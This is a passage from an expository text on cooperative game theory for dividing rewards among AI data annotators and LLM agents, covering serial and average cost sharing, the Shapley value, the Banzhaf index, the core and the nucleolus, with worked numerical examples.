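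In *Average Cost Pricing versus Serial Cost-Sharing*, Moulin and Shenker (1994) proved that this correspondence covers every method that satisfies constant returns and additivity in the cost function, which here is the reward function. Under additivity, if the reward is the sum of a model's scores on English and French tests, each contributor receives the same total whether the scores are divided together or separately. Constant returns requires that if every unit adds the same amount to the reward, each contributor receives that amount times the number of units it supplies.

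Koster (2011), in *Consistent cost sharing*, states the result as

x_i = ∫₀^Q F′(t) dr_i(q, t),

where r_i(q, t) is contributor i's award when a claims rule divides t units among claims q. The claims rule must satisfy endowment monotonicity.

The theorem can be explained using a reward function that pays 1 for each of the first t labels and nothing for the rest. When t is at most 900, the reward to be divided is t. Additivity and constant returns together ensure that no annotator receives more than one unit per label supplied, so this is a claims problem. Raising t by one adds the value of the next label, and the change in the annotators' shares shows who receives it. Any production function is a weighted sum of these single-label values, so additivity determines all the shares.

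Moulin matches the proportional rule with average sharing, equal awards with serial sharing, and random arrival with Shapley-Shubik. The integral also gives a method for equal losses and one for the Talmud rule:

| Claims rule | Sharing method | 100 labels | 200 labels | 600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | Average | 3.33 | 6.67 | 20.00 |
| Equal awards | Serial | 5.77 | 8.29 | 15.93 |
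| Random arrival | Shapley-Shubik | 4.76 | 7.75 | 17.49 |
| Equal losses | No common name | 1.84 | 4.08 | 24.08 |
| Talmud | No common name | 4.95 | 7.68 | 17.36 |

A contributor does well when the rule credits it with the valuable labels. Equal awards satisfies small claims early, when labels are worth most, while equal losses satisfies them late, so the third annotator gets all of the first 400 labels, which are worth 20 of the 30. With the 300-label threshold, equal losses would favour the small annotators, giving 100, 200 and 300.

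### What singles out average and serial sharing

Moulin and Shenker's 1994 paper characterises average sharing by additivity and monotonicity in the cost function. Monotonicity requires that no contributor's share falls when the cost function is replaced by one that is at least as high at every quantity.

With constant returns, monotonicity alone is enough. Let L be the straight line from zero through the actual reward, so that L(900) = 30, and let G be the higher of F and L at each point. All three functions equal 30 at 900 labels. Moving from F to G can't lower anyone's share, and the total stays at 30, so no share changes. The same is true of moving from L to G. The shares under F are therefore the shares under L, which constant returns makes proportional to supply. (Constant returns is needed because an equal split also satisfies additivity and monotonicity.)

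Average sharing therefore uses only one value of F, the reward the team earned. Serial sharing also requires F(300) and F(500), which nobody has observed. If a revised estimate raised F(300) but left F(500) and F(900) unchanged, the first annotator would gain and the others would lose.

The axiom that distinguishes serial sharing in the 1994 paper is called Free Lunch. Hougaard and Østerdal (2007) explain it for costs in *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing*. If producing n times agent i's demand would cost nothing, then agent i pays nothing, and removing agent i, with a suitable change to the cost function, leaves the other agents' shares the same. Serial sharing is the only method that satisfies this axiom together with additivity, constant returns and the requirement that agents with larger demands never pay less.

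Free Lunch seems generous when applied to costs but harsh when applied to rewards. In the threshold example, the first annotator received nothing because three times its supply was worth nothing. Axioms written for costs can lose their moral appeal when applied to rewards, even if the mathematics still holds.

### Inputs of different kinds

Scale invariance is important because labels and computing time have no common unit. It requires that changing an input's unit, for example from hours to minutes, doesn't change the shares. Demand monotonicity requires that a contributor doesn't receive less for supplying more.

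Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, study additive methods that satisfy the null-contributor axiom. They show that different pairs of axioms lead to different methods:

| Axiom | Shapley-Shubik | Serial | Aumann-Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale invariance | yes | no | yes |
| Demand monotonicity | yes | yes | no |
| Average sharing when inputs are of one kind | no | no | yes |
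| Cap on shares when inputs are of one kind | no | yes | no |

Scale invariance and demand monotonicity characterise the random-order values, a family of weighted averages over orders of arrival. Shapley-Shubik is the member that weights all orders equally. In each of the other columns, the two axioms marked "yes" characterise that column's method. No method satisfies any other combination of the four axioms.

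The serial method raises every input from zero at the same speed, stops each one when it reaches the amount supplied, and pays contributors the marginal value of their own inputs along the way. With 100 labels and 16 hours of computing time, the label firm gets 17.33 and the computing firm gets 2.67. If the computing time is measured as 960 minutes instead, the label firm gets 7.57 and the computing firm gets 12.43, even though the work is the same. The method is therefore hard to defend for different kinds of inputs unless the parties can agree on a unit.

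Aumann-Shapley pricing has a different problem, which is that a firm can lose its whole reward by contributing more. Suppose each usable training example requires one image and one label, so the reward is F = min{images, labels}, and one firm supplies 10 images. If the other firm supplies 9 labels, labels are scarce at every stage, so the label firm gets all 9 units of reward. If it supplies 11 labels, images are scarce at every stage, so the image firm gets all 10 units and the label firm gets nothing.

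Shapley-Shubik avoids both problems. It also satisfies ordinality, a stronger condition than scale invariance, which requires the shares to stay the same under essentially any increasing change of measuring scale, such as from a dataset's size to the logarithm of its size. *Ordinal cost sharing* (Sprumont, 1998) uses ordinality to characterise the method.

But two contributors can lose by both supplying more. Suppose a model worth 60 requires a computing cluster and 100 labels, and anything less earns nothing. If two annotators supply 50 labels each, all three contributors are needed, and each gets 20. If both annotators supply 100, either one is enough, so they get 10 each and the cluster's owner gets 40. Each annotator had a reason to expand, because one who supplied 100 labels while the other stayed at 50 would have received 30.

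Group demand monotonicity rules this out. In its original form, it requires that when a group of agents raise their demands, not all of them pay less. For rewards, it requires that when a group of contributors supply more, not all of them receive less. *An Axiomatization of the Serial Cost-Sharing Method* (Sprumont, 2010) uses it as the key axiom to characterise Friedman and Moulin's serial method. In the cluster example, the serial method gives everyone the same share before and after the expansion, because the first 50 labels from each annotator already complete the set.

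The characterisation is a strong argument for serial sharing when groups of suppliers decide how much to invest, but the dependence on units remains. Téjédo and Truchon report a 1996 result by Van Kolpin that no extension of serial sharing to several goods can be both additive and scale invariant.

### How much will each contributor supply?

So far we have mostly taken supplies as fixed, but annotators can work more or less in response to the method. Moulin and Shenker's 1992 paper studies a fixed group of agents with convex, monotonic preferences who order output from a shared technology with decreasing returns. Under serial sharing, their choices have a unique Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by deviating alone. Groups can't gain by deviating together either. No other smooth method has a unique equilibrium for all such preferences.

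Suppose a label costs the three annotators 0.02887, 0.02236 and 0.01667 units of reward to produce, respectively. Under serial sharing, an annotator's next label earns F′(z), where z is the total number of labels there would be if nobody supplied more than that annotator.

1. Since z is at most three times an annotator's own supply, the first annotator should supply at least 100 labels, the second at least 167 and the third at least 300, whatever the others do.
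2. The first annotator can work out that the others will supply more than 100. For this annotator, z is therefore three times its own supply, and exactly 100 labels is best.
3. The second annotator can then work out that 200 is best, and the third that 600 is best.

There is only one equilibrium, so no annotator has to guess which one the others expect. Under average sharing with the same costs, the first annotator supplies nothing, and the others supply about 415 and 1,062 labels. These two produce too many because each extra label lowers the average price, and the other annotator bears part of that loss.

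After labelling costs, the group gains 12.6 under serial sharing and 11.5 under average sharing. The largest supplier would still prefer average sharing, which leaves it with 9.9 instead of 5.9. The group would gain even more, 15 in total, if the third annotator produced all 900 labels.

Decreasing returns are essential to the result. *Decreasing serial cost sharing under economies of scale* (de Frutos, 1998) shows that with increasing returns, a smooth and strictly monotonic method can guarantee an equilibrium for all convex and monotonic preferences only if it is dictatorial. The 1992 theorem therefore does not cover a cluster whose cost per hour falls as users order more time.

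### Where AI work fits the model

The method suits labels of similar quality and hours on identical chips. The production function F is harder to obtain. Developers often fit scaling curves, which predict a model's error from the amount of data or computing power used to train it. Such a curve can serve as F once someone decides how much reward a given reduction in error is worth.

The reward should also be zero when nobody supplies anything. A pretrained model already performs at some level before it sees new labels, so contributors can divide only the improvement. Hougaard and Østerdal point out that serial sharing would not be continuous if F(0) were positive.

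Uncertainty about the curve affects the serial shares but not the average shares. Suppose the team earns 30 from 900 labels, but the true exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.5. The serial shares change from 5.77, 8.29 and 15.93 to 7.19, 8.98 and 13.83. The smallest annotator's share rises by a quarter, even though the team's result fits both exponents. Training on subsets of 300 and 500 labels would help show which curve is right.

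De Frutos's decreasing serial method relies even more on the curve. It starts from the case where everyone supplies as much as the largest supplier. For the annotators, this requires estimating F at 1,800 labels, twice as many as anyone has collected, and the method gives them 7.12, 8.74 and 14.14.

A curve that depends only on the total also treats labels as interchangeable. They aren't if two annotators label the same images, if one is careless, or if one has rarer expertise. Suppose two annotators supply 100 labels each, one in a common language where each label is worth 1 and the other in a rare language where each is worth 3. Moulin and Sprumont (2006), in *Responsibility and cross-subsidization in cost sharing*, distinguish two views. Under full responsibility, contributors answer for the difference in value, so the shares are 100 and 300. Under partial responsibility, equal quantities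 earn equal amounts, so each gets 200. Which view to use depends on whether the annotators chose their languages or the developer assigned them, and the production function doesn't contain that information.

The theory fits the planner, the coder and the tester much less well. It assumes that more input never lowers the reward, but a plan with more tokens isn't necessarily better. Dividing the reward by token count would also encourage padding. If the coder doubled its 40,000 tokens without improving the program, average sharing would raise its share from 25.7 to 40.

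An operator could still estimate Aumann-Shapley shares by setting all token budgets to 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of their full size, and slightly changing each agent's budget in turn at each level. Ten levels would require about 40 settings for three agents and 1,010 for a hundred. The latter is far fewer than the number of subsets of a hundred agents, though each setting would need repeated runs because results vary by chance. The experiment is informative only if an agent on a small budget does a smaller version of its usual job. A tester whose budget runs out before it reports a bug may contribute nothing. If an agent can only be present or absent, the divider has to use coalition values.

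## What if the value of every subset is known?

The table for the planner, the coder and the tester gives a coalition value for every subset, so the divider can see what each agent adds to any group. But an agent's marginal contribution depends on which group it joins. A adds 20 when it works alone, 50 when it joins either B or C, and 70 when it joins both.

The Shapley value averages these contributions over the six orders of joining:

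| Order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| A, C, B | 20 | 40 | 30 |
| B, A, C | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| B, C, A | 70 | 10 | 10 |
| C, A, B | 50 | 40 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 46.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |

Every row sums to 90, so the averages do too. In general, contributor i's share is

φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all subsets S that don't contain i. The first bracket is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. With three agents, it is 1/3 for joining nobody, 1/6 for joining each single agent, and 1/3 for joining both.

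*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the Shapley value as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Players join in random order only so that everyone is treated alike, even though in a real system the planner has to work before the coder does.

Averaging also gives credit to contributors who can replace each other, which leave-one-out claims did not. Two coders who could each earn the full 90 alone now get 45 each instead of 0. One of Shapley's examples is a market for gloves in which a matching pair is worth $1 and a single glove is worth nothing. With one left glove and two right gloves, the left glove's owner gets 0.667 and the others get 0.167 each, although competition would drive the price of right gloves to zero. Likewise, if earning 90 takes a planner and either of two interchangeable coders, the planner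 gets 60 and each coder gets 15.

### Why the axioms leave only one rule

Shapley proved in 1953 that this is the only rule that satisfies balance, symmetry, the null-contributor axiom and additivity. His own list had three axioms, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value*, because the first combined balance with the null-contributor axiom.

The proof starts with a simple kind of task called a unanimity game, where the reward is a fixed amount c if every member of some group T is present and 0 otherwise. Anyone outside T is null and gets 0. The members of T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares, and by balance each share is c/|T|.

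Every coalitional game is a sum of such tasks. The three-agent team breaks down into the amounts that explained the surplus in the leave-one-out contributions: 20 for A, 10 for B, 30 for A and B together, 30 for A and C, 10 for B and C, and −10 for all three. Additivity then determines the shares:

- A: 20 + 15 + 15 − 3.3 = 46.7
- B: 10 + 15 + 5 − 3.3 = 26.7
- C: 0 + 15 + 5 − 3.3 = 16.7

The axioms determined every step, so no other rule satisfies all four. The Shapley value therefore splits each joint gain or loss equally among the agents that produce it.

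You can't work out what a smaller team would earn by adding up its members' shares. A and B's shares total 73.3, but they earn only 60 without C. No other set of shares would avoid this problem. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) proves that one number per agent can reproduce the value of every group only if the agents never interact.

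### Is additivity a fair requirement?

Additivity allows the rewards for two tasks to be divided separately and each contributor's shares added up, provided that every group's total reward is the sum of what it earns on each task.

Suppose A and B are both needed for a task worth 90, and C does another task, worth 10, alone. Splitting the reward equally among contributors that aren't null satisfies the other three axioms. This rule gives A, B and C 45, 45 and 0 for the first task and 0, 0 and 10 for the second. If the operator puts both tasks into one account, the rule gives each of them 33.3, so C gains 23.3 from a change in bookkeeping. Under the Shapley value, the totals are 45, 45 and 10 either way.

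The same reasoning applies to a reward with several terms. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (2026) subtracts the agents' running costs from each coalition's value before computing credit. If an agent's cost doesn't depend on which other agents are present, additivity implies that its net credit is its credit for quality minus its own cost. With costs of 10, 5 and 20, the three agents would get 36.7, 21.7 and −3.3, which sum to the net reward of 55.

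The team is better off keeping the tester, C, even though its share is negative. Without C, the reward would fall by 30 and the costs by only 20. The paper proposes using predicted credit to decide which agents to call, but a router that predicted the Shapley value perfectly would wrongly skip C once A and B were on the team.

The main objection to additivity is that rewards often don't add up. If a program earns its reward only when it passes both a functional test and a security review, there are no two separate rewards to sum. Similarly, when two tasks compete for the same computing budget, a group's result on both may be lower than the sum of its results on each. Additivity can also conflict with good incentives. For example, Doron-Arad and Mossel's impossibility result no longer holds if additivity is dropped.

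*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) quotes the game theorists Martin Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein, who called additivity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent" as symmetry and the null-contributor axiom. The paper considers a model that multiplies independent inputs, each averaging zero. If we average over an absent input, the output is zero, so only the full set of inputs has any value. With inputs of 1 and 100, the output is 100 and each input gets 50. Symmetry and balance are enough to force this split, so the example is a good warning about explanations but not much of an argument against additivity.

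Another objection is that a contributor's share of one task shouldn't depend on how the rule treats unrelated tasks. *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) largely answers this by showing that the axioms need to hold only for games built by adding and subtracting subgames of the original game. For instance, the joint gain of 30 for A and B is what they earn together minus what each earns alone, so the proof uses only values from the original task.

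The Shapley value can also be derived without additivity. *Coalitional Manipulations and Immunity of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes additivity as less normatively appealing than the other axioms and replaces it with protection against manipulation by groups. Young (1982), in *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity*, uses a monotonicity condition instead, and Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell use consistency. Someone who rejects additivity may therefore still have reason to accept the Shapley value.

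### The Banzhaf index and other semivalues

The Banzhaf index, originally a measure of voting power, gives equal weight to every subset a contributor could join. With three agents, each has four marginal contributions:

- A: (20 + 50 + 50 + 70)/4 = 47.5
- B: (10 + 40 + 20 + 40)/4 = 27.5
- C: (0 + 30 + 10 + 30)/4 = 17.5

The Banzhaf shares sum to 92.5, which is 2.5 more than the team reward. The two rules divide individual earnings and pair gains the same way but differ on the three-way loss of 10. The Shapley value subtracts 3.3 from each agent's share, while the Banzhaf index subtracts 2.5.

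The gap can be much larger. If ten agents are all indispensable to a reward of 90, each agent adds value only when it joins all nine others, which is 1 of the 512 possible subsets of the other agents. Each agent's Banzhaf index is therefore 90/512, or about 0.18, so the ten together receive less than 2. The Shapley value gives each of them 9.

Both rules are semivalues, which are weighted averages of a contributor's marginal contributions whose weights depend only on subset size. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) explains that any fixed weighted average of marginal contributions satisfies additivity and the null-contributor axiom, and that adding symmetry makes the weights depend only on size. Only the Shapley value's weights also guarantee balance.

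| Semivalue | Weight on joining 0, 1 and 2 others | A | B | C | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo earnings | 1, 0, 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Shapley value | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 46.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 | 90 |
| Banzhaf index | 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | 47.5 | 27.5 | 17.5 | 92.5 |
| Leave-one-out | 0, 0, 1 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 140 |

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) trains teams of language-model agents and describes the credit it gives each agent as an approximation of the Shapley value. But it computes the team's reward minus the reward with that agent masked, which is the leave-one-out contribution in the last row of the table. Garrido-Merchán notes that this contribution is a single term of the Shapley formula, with a weight of 1/n, and that it equals the Shapley value when the agents' contributions simply add up.

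### What counts as being absent?

All these calculations depend on what "without C" means. In Shapley's economic models, v(S) is the amount that S can be sure of winning whatever the others do. In an AI system, the others are usually absent rather than hostile, and a developer can represent their absence in at least four ways:

- Remove the agent and run the rest. This works only if the remaining system still runs, which a pipeline may not do without its middle stage.
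- Replace the agent's behaviour with a default. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Counterfactual Credits for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace an absent agent's action with a vector of zeros.
- Average over what the agent might have done under its current policy. Ben-Gal and Tong call this "retention".
- Retrain the system without the contributor, which is common for data.

Suppose the original table came from removing agents. A default planner that passes the task description straight to the coder might raise B's value alone from 10 to 40, and the value of B and C from 20 to 60. Alternatively, A and B might learn to check their own work if the developer retrained them without a tester, which would raise their value from 60 to 80. The Shapley values would be:

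| Treatment of absent agents | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 46.7 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Default planner | 28.3 | 43.3 | 18.3 |
| A and B retrained without C | 50 | 30 | 10 |

The axioms determine the division only after someone has chosen v. The full team behaves identically and earns 90 in all three cases, and every row satisfies all four axioms. But using the default planner gives the coder a larger share than the planner, and retraining cuts the tester's share by 40%.

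The choice can even change the amount to be divided. In an example from Ben-Gal and Tong, a router picks agent 1's answer with probability 0.8 and agent 2's with probability 0.2, and a correct answer earns 1. If both answers are correct, removing either agent still leaves a reward of 1, so each agent's Shapley value is 0.5.

Now suppose that agent 1 normally gets this question right half the time and agent 2 gets it right 90% of the time. If we average over an absent agent's possible answers, the expected reward is 0.58 with neither answer fixed, 0.98 with only agent 1's fixed, 0.60 with only agent 2's, and 1 with both. Agent 1's share is 0.40 and agent 2's is 0.02. These sum to 0.42, the improvement over 0.58, because v must be zero when no agent is present. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) notes that subtracting the empty group's value from every coalition leaves all marginal contributions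 unchanged.

Removal gives the agents equal credit because either could have answered alone, while averaging rewards agent 1 for doing better than usual. Averaging also has an advantage in training. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that every marginal contribution computed by averaging gives the correct expected policy update. Under removal, they can guarantee this only for the leave-one-out contribution, so a Shapley value based on removal includes terms without that guarantee.

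Explanations of a model's predictions raise the same issue, with input features as the contributors. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes a linear model that uses height, weight and gender. When zero stands for an absent feature, a man's gender gets a share of 0 if the data code men as 0 and −10 if they code men as 1, even though the model and the man are the same. Using the average instead of zero removes this discrepancy, but the average gender is a value between 0 and 1 that never occurs in the data. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) also warns that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point.

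When features are related, the averages also depend on how absent features are drawn. Suppose a model uses only postcode, and postcode perfectly predicts ethnicity in the data. The model predicts 1 for one person and 0 on average. If absent features are drawn independently of the known ones, postcode gets 1 and ethnicity gets 0. If they are drawn to match the known ones, knowing either feature is enough to predict 1, so each gets 0.5. Both results satisfy the null-contributor axiom, because ethnicity is null only when the draws are independent.

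An auditor looking for hidden discrimination may prefer the matched draws, and a programmer checking what the code uses may prefer the independent ones. But Kumar and colleagues explain that matched draws require a model of how all the features are related, while independent draws can test the system on combinations of features that never occur, where its output may mean little.

### Estimating the shares from samples

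Permutation sampling avoids evaluating every subset. It draws a random order, adds the agents one at a time, records how much each one changes the value, and averages the results over many orders. For 20 agents, one order takes 20 evaluations.

The typical error falls with the square root of the number of orders, so halving it takes four times as many. If rewards lie between 0 and 90 and adding an agent never lowers them, a standard probability bound shows that 1,083 orders are enough to put all twenty estimates within 5 of the true shares with 95% probability. This takes at most 21,660 evaluations, compared with 1,048,575 for the full table. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) develops bounds that hold for any finite number of samples. It also proposes stratified sampling, which divides the marginal contributions into groups and samples each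 group separately.

Pairing each order with its reverse can also help, because it splits each pair's gain equally between its two members. For the three-agent team, the orders A, B, C and C, B, A give averages of 45, 30 and 15 for A, B and C, close to the true values of 46.7, 26.7 and 16.7.

If the coalition values themselves are exact, the axioms survive sampling to different degrees:

| Axiom | Same orders for all agents | Separate samples for each agent |
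|---|---|---|
| Balance | exact | approximate |
| Null contributor | exact | exact |
| Additivity | exact if both tasks use the same orders | exact if both tasks use the same samples |
| Symmetry | approximate | approximate |

Balance holds exactly when all agents' shares are estimated from the same orders, because the marginal contributions in each order sum to the team reward. A null agent adds zero wherever it joins, so its estimated share is exactly zero. But language models' results vary from run to run, and this noise can give a null agent a small positive or negative share.

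Symmetry fails in almost any finite sample, because two interchangeable agents usually join at different points. A sample can also rank agents incorrectly. B adds at least as much as C to every group, yet a sample containing only the order B, A, C gives B 10 and C 30.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Probably Approximate Shapley Fairness with Applications in Machine Learning*, found that identical training examples received different estimated values, which matters if the values set prices. They replaced the exact axioms with approximate ones. A null contributor's estimate must be close to zero, interchangeable contributors' estimates must be close to each other, and a more valuable contributor's estimate can't be far below a less valuable one's. All three conditions must hold together with a chosen probability.

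To meet their fairness conditions with fewer evaluations, Zhou and colleagues give the next evaluation to the contributor whose estimate is least reliable relative to the size of its share. In the three-agent team, this is the tester, C, which needs about 3.5 times as many samples as A to reach the same reliability, ignoring a small constant in their measure. The drawback is that sampling each contributor separately loses exact balance, which Zhou and colleagues leave out of their fairness conditions because they consider it unsuitable for machine learning.

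Li and colleagues sample five subsets per agent at each time step and accept that this may "slightly break" balance and symmetry. For the planner, five random samples would give a typical error of about 9 on a share of 46.7, which is more than slight. During training, these errors can average out because each step uses fresh samples, but a payment calculated once from five samples would keep its error.

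Sampling also assumes that the divider can choose which subsets to run. *Statistical Cost Sharing* (2017) studies a divider who sees only the costs of subsets drawn from some distribution. If that distribution matches the weights in the Shapley formula, the divider can approximate the Shapley value as closely as desired. Logs from a working AI system are unlikely to match those weights. If the logs contain only large teams, no number of them will give direct evidence of what agents earn alone or in pairs.

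## Should everyone get at least what they could earn alone?

Individual rationality requires each contributor to get at least its solo value: x_i ≥ v({i}). The planner (A) must therefore get at least 20, the coder (B) at least 10 and the tester (C) at least 0. This is a weak requirement, since 60 of the 90 remains after everyone has received the minimum.

The same reasoning applies to groups. A and B can earn 60 without C, so if their shares came to only 55, they would do better on their own. The core is the set of balanced divisions that give every subset S at least v(S). Because the shares sum to 90, giving A and B at least 60 means giving C at most 30, which is C's leave-one-out contribution. The pairs therefore set a ceiling for each agent, and the solo values set a floor:

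- A gets between 20 and 70.
- B gets between 10 and 40.
- C gets between 0 and 30.

Any division of the 90 within these limits is in the core. This includes an equal split, the Shapley value and the awards from all five claims rules.

### The nucleolus

One way to choose a single division is to make the smallest margin of any subset as large as possible. A subset's margin is what its members receive minus what they could earn without the others. C's margin is x_C, and the margin of A and B together is 30 − x_C. The smaller of these is largest when x_C = 15, where both are 15. Similarly, B's margin is x_B − 10 and the margin of A and C together is 40 − x_B, and both are 15 when x_B = 25. A gets the remaining 50.

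| Subset | Earns without the rest | Nucleolus gives | Margin | Shapley value gives | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 50 | 30 | 46.7 | 26.7 |
| B | 10 | 25 | 15 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| C | 0 | 15 | 15 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| A, B | 60 | 75 | 15 | 73.3 | 13.3 |
| A, C | 50 | 65 | 15 | 63.3 | 13.3 |
| B, C | 20 | 40 | 20 | 43.3 | 23.3 |

This division, (50, 25, 15), is the nucleolus. The nucleolus makes the smallest margin as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on, until only one division remains. The Talmud rule gives the nucleolus of the coalitional game that the leave-one-out claims imply. It gave 52.5, 22.5 and 15 because B's solo value in that game is 0 instead of 10.

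The least core stops after the first step. It relaxes the core by letting every subset fall short by up to ε, then takes the smallest ε that some division can satisfy. *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games* (Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan, 2026) allows ε to be negative, so here the smallest ε is −15 and the least core contains only the nucleolus. Many authors require ε ≥ 0, which makes the least core the same as the core whenever the core isn't empty.

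The Shapley value lies in the core of this game because the game is convex, which means a contributor adds at least as much to a larger group as to any smaller group within it. A's marginal contributions of 20, 50 and 70 follow this pattern.

To see why convexity is enough, suppose the agents join one at a time, in any order, and each receives the value it adds. By convexity, each member of S adds at least as much to the agents already present as it would to the earlier members of S alone. The members of S therefore receive at least v(S) in total. Every order gives a core division, so the average over all orders is in the core too.

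### When one contributor can replace another

In the earlier example, a team needs its planner, A, and either of two interchangeable coders, B or C. Here its program is worth 1. This game isn't convex, because B adds 1 to A alone but nothing to A and C together. A and B can earn 1 without C, so C gets nothing in the core. B gets nothing for the same reason, so the only core division is (1, 0, 0). The Shapley shares keep their earlier proportions, (2/3, 1/6, 1/6).

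A defender of the core can argue that the Shapley shares would not survive bargaining if the agents had owners. A's owner could offer C's owner 1/4 to leave B out and keep 3/4, so both would gain. B's owner could respond by accepting less than 1/4, and the bidding would continue until the coder's price reached zero. On this argument, paying B and C 1/6 each is paying more than the market price.

A defender of the Shapley value can reply that somebody still has to write the code. If neither B nor C earns anything, neither has a reason to take part, and if both stay out, A earns nothing. (1, 0, 0) is also misleading as an explanation, because it suggests that coding didn't matter.

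Core shares can also change greatly when the number of contributors of each type changes slightly. Suppose each program needs one planner and one coder and is worth 1. With two planners and three coders, removing any one coder doesn't reduce the total value, so the core gives each planner 1 and each coder 0. If two more planners join, the core gives each planner 0 and each coder 1. A planner's Shapley value also falls, but only from 0.65 to 0.27.

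Garrido-Merchán treats the core and the Shapley value as answers to different questions, since only the core shows what a contributor could insist on. A buyer needs the core to find the least it must pay to keep a team together, while the Shapley value is needed to explain how the program came about.

### When the core is empty

Even individual rationality can be impossible when agents are redundant. The redundant pair earn 10 each alone but only 12 together, so no balanced division gives both agents 10. The least core gives each agent 6, which is 4 less than it could earn alone.

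Whether this is unfair depends on what the two could earn after splitting up. If each has its own customer, they should work separately and earn 20 in total. But if both would sell to the same customer, who needs only one program, they can't both earn 10 by leaving. Each solo value assumes the other agent is absent, so the two values don't describe what happens when the team breaks up.

*Feature Attribution* (Acharya and de Raaij, 2026) gives a case in which the full group shouldn't form. Two students save $6 by sharing a taxi, but a third needs such a long detour that the three save nothing by riding together. With no savings to divide, the first two can't get the $6 they would save without the third, and the sensible solution is for the third student to take another taxi.

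The core can be empty even when the full team is the best arrangement. Suppose any two of three reviewers can approve a program worth 1. A division in the core must give each pair at least 1, so the three pairs' shares must sum to at least 3. But each reviewer belongs to two pairs, so those shares sum to twice the program's worth, which is only 2.

Olga Bondareva in 1963 and, independently, Shapley (1967), in *On balanced sets and cores*, found the general condition for the core to be nonempty. Suppose each contributor has one day to divide among the subsets they belong to. If subset S works for a fraction λ_S of the day, it earns λ_S v(S). A schedule is balanced if it uses each contributor's whole day, so that for every contributor i, the fractions λ_S over all subsets containing i sum to 1. The Bondareva–Shapley theorem states that the core is nonempty exactly when no balanced schedule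 earns more than v(N), the reward of the full team.

If a core division exists, no schedule can earn more than v(N). Each S receives a total share x(S) of at least v(S), so a schedule's earnings, Σ λ_S v(S), are at most Σ λ_S x(S). Each contributor's share appears in that second sum with weights adding to 1, so the sum equals the total of all shares, v(N). The converse follows from linear programming duality.

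For the reviewers, having each pair work half a day earns 1.5, which is more than the full team's 1. With three contributors, there are only five schedules to check besides the full team. In the planner's team, everyone working alone earns a total of 30. One agent working alone while the other two work together earns 40, 60 or 60, depending on which agent is alone, and having each pair work half a day earns 65. None of these exceeds the full team's 90, so the core isn't empty.

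Comparing leave-one-out contributions with the team reward is often a quicker way to show that a core is empty. No contributor's core share can exceed that contributor's leave-one-out contribution, so the core is empty whenever these contributions sum to less than the team reward. Training data often meets this condition, because each additional example usually adds less than the one before.

### Harmful contributors

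The least core always exists, but it may contain many divisions. In an example from Kera and colleagues, four useful contributors add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two others add 5 each. The four useful contributors earn a bonus of 60 if they are all present and both of the others are absent. So the four earn 100 by themselves, but the full team earns only 50.

The Shapley value gives 3 to each of the two harmful contributors, because they help in most groups. Every least-core division instead gives them −20 in total. The smallest possible ε is 30, so the useful four must receive at least 70, which is 20 more than the total reward of 50. *Seeing Through Distractions* (Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera, 2026) uses the same reasoning to show that the least core gives a group at most its leave-one-out contribution plus ε.

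But the least core doesn't determine how to split the −20 between the two harmful contributors. The solver that Kera and colleagues used returned 5 and −25. The least-core division with the smallest sum of squares gives them −10 each. However, it also gives each of the four useful contributors 17.5, even though one adds more than twice as much as another. The nucleolus gives −10 to each harmful contributor and 13.5, 15.5, 19.5 and 21.5 to the useful ones. So anyone who reports a least-core division should say how they chose it.

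Sampling only some subsets makes harmful contributors harder to find, because the damage shows up in only a few subsets. Kera and colleagues tested games of 10 and 14 players using the smallest-sum-of-squares choice. With every subset available, the resulting ranking identified useful and harmful players perfectly. With a random 10% of subsets, average precision (a ranking score whose maximum is 1) was 0.98 for useful players but fell to 0.88 for harmful ones.

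### The core in machine learning

Yan and Procaccia argued for the core in *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core* (2021), when virtually all work on valuing features or training data used the Shapley value. They argued that a data buyer must give groups of vendors a reason not to opt out, which the Shapley axioms don't ensure. They thought the core's lack of additivity mattered little, because the buyer can define v as accuracy on the whole test set instead of adding up shares from separate test examples. They also cited behavioural studies in which the core predicted how people divide payments in markets.

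Computing the least core requires one constraint for every subset of contributors, so Yan and Procaccia sampled subsets at random and used only their constraints. They proved that the number of samples needed to satisfy nearly all the constraints grows roughly in proportion to the number of contributors, but that a similar approximation of the nucleolus needs exponentially many.

Their paper also states that in convex games the Shapley value equals the egalitarian core division, which is the core division with the smallest sum of squares. The planner's team is a counterexample, since its egalitarian core division is (30, 30, 30), which differs from its Shapley value.

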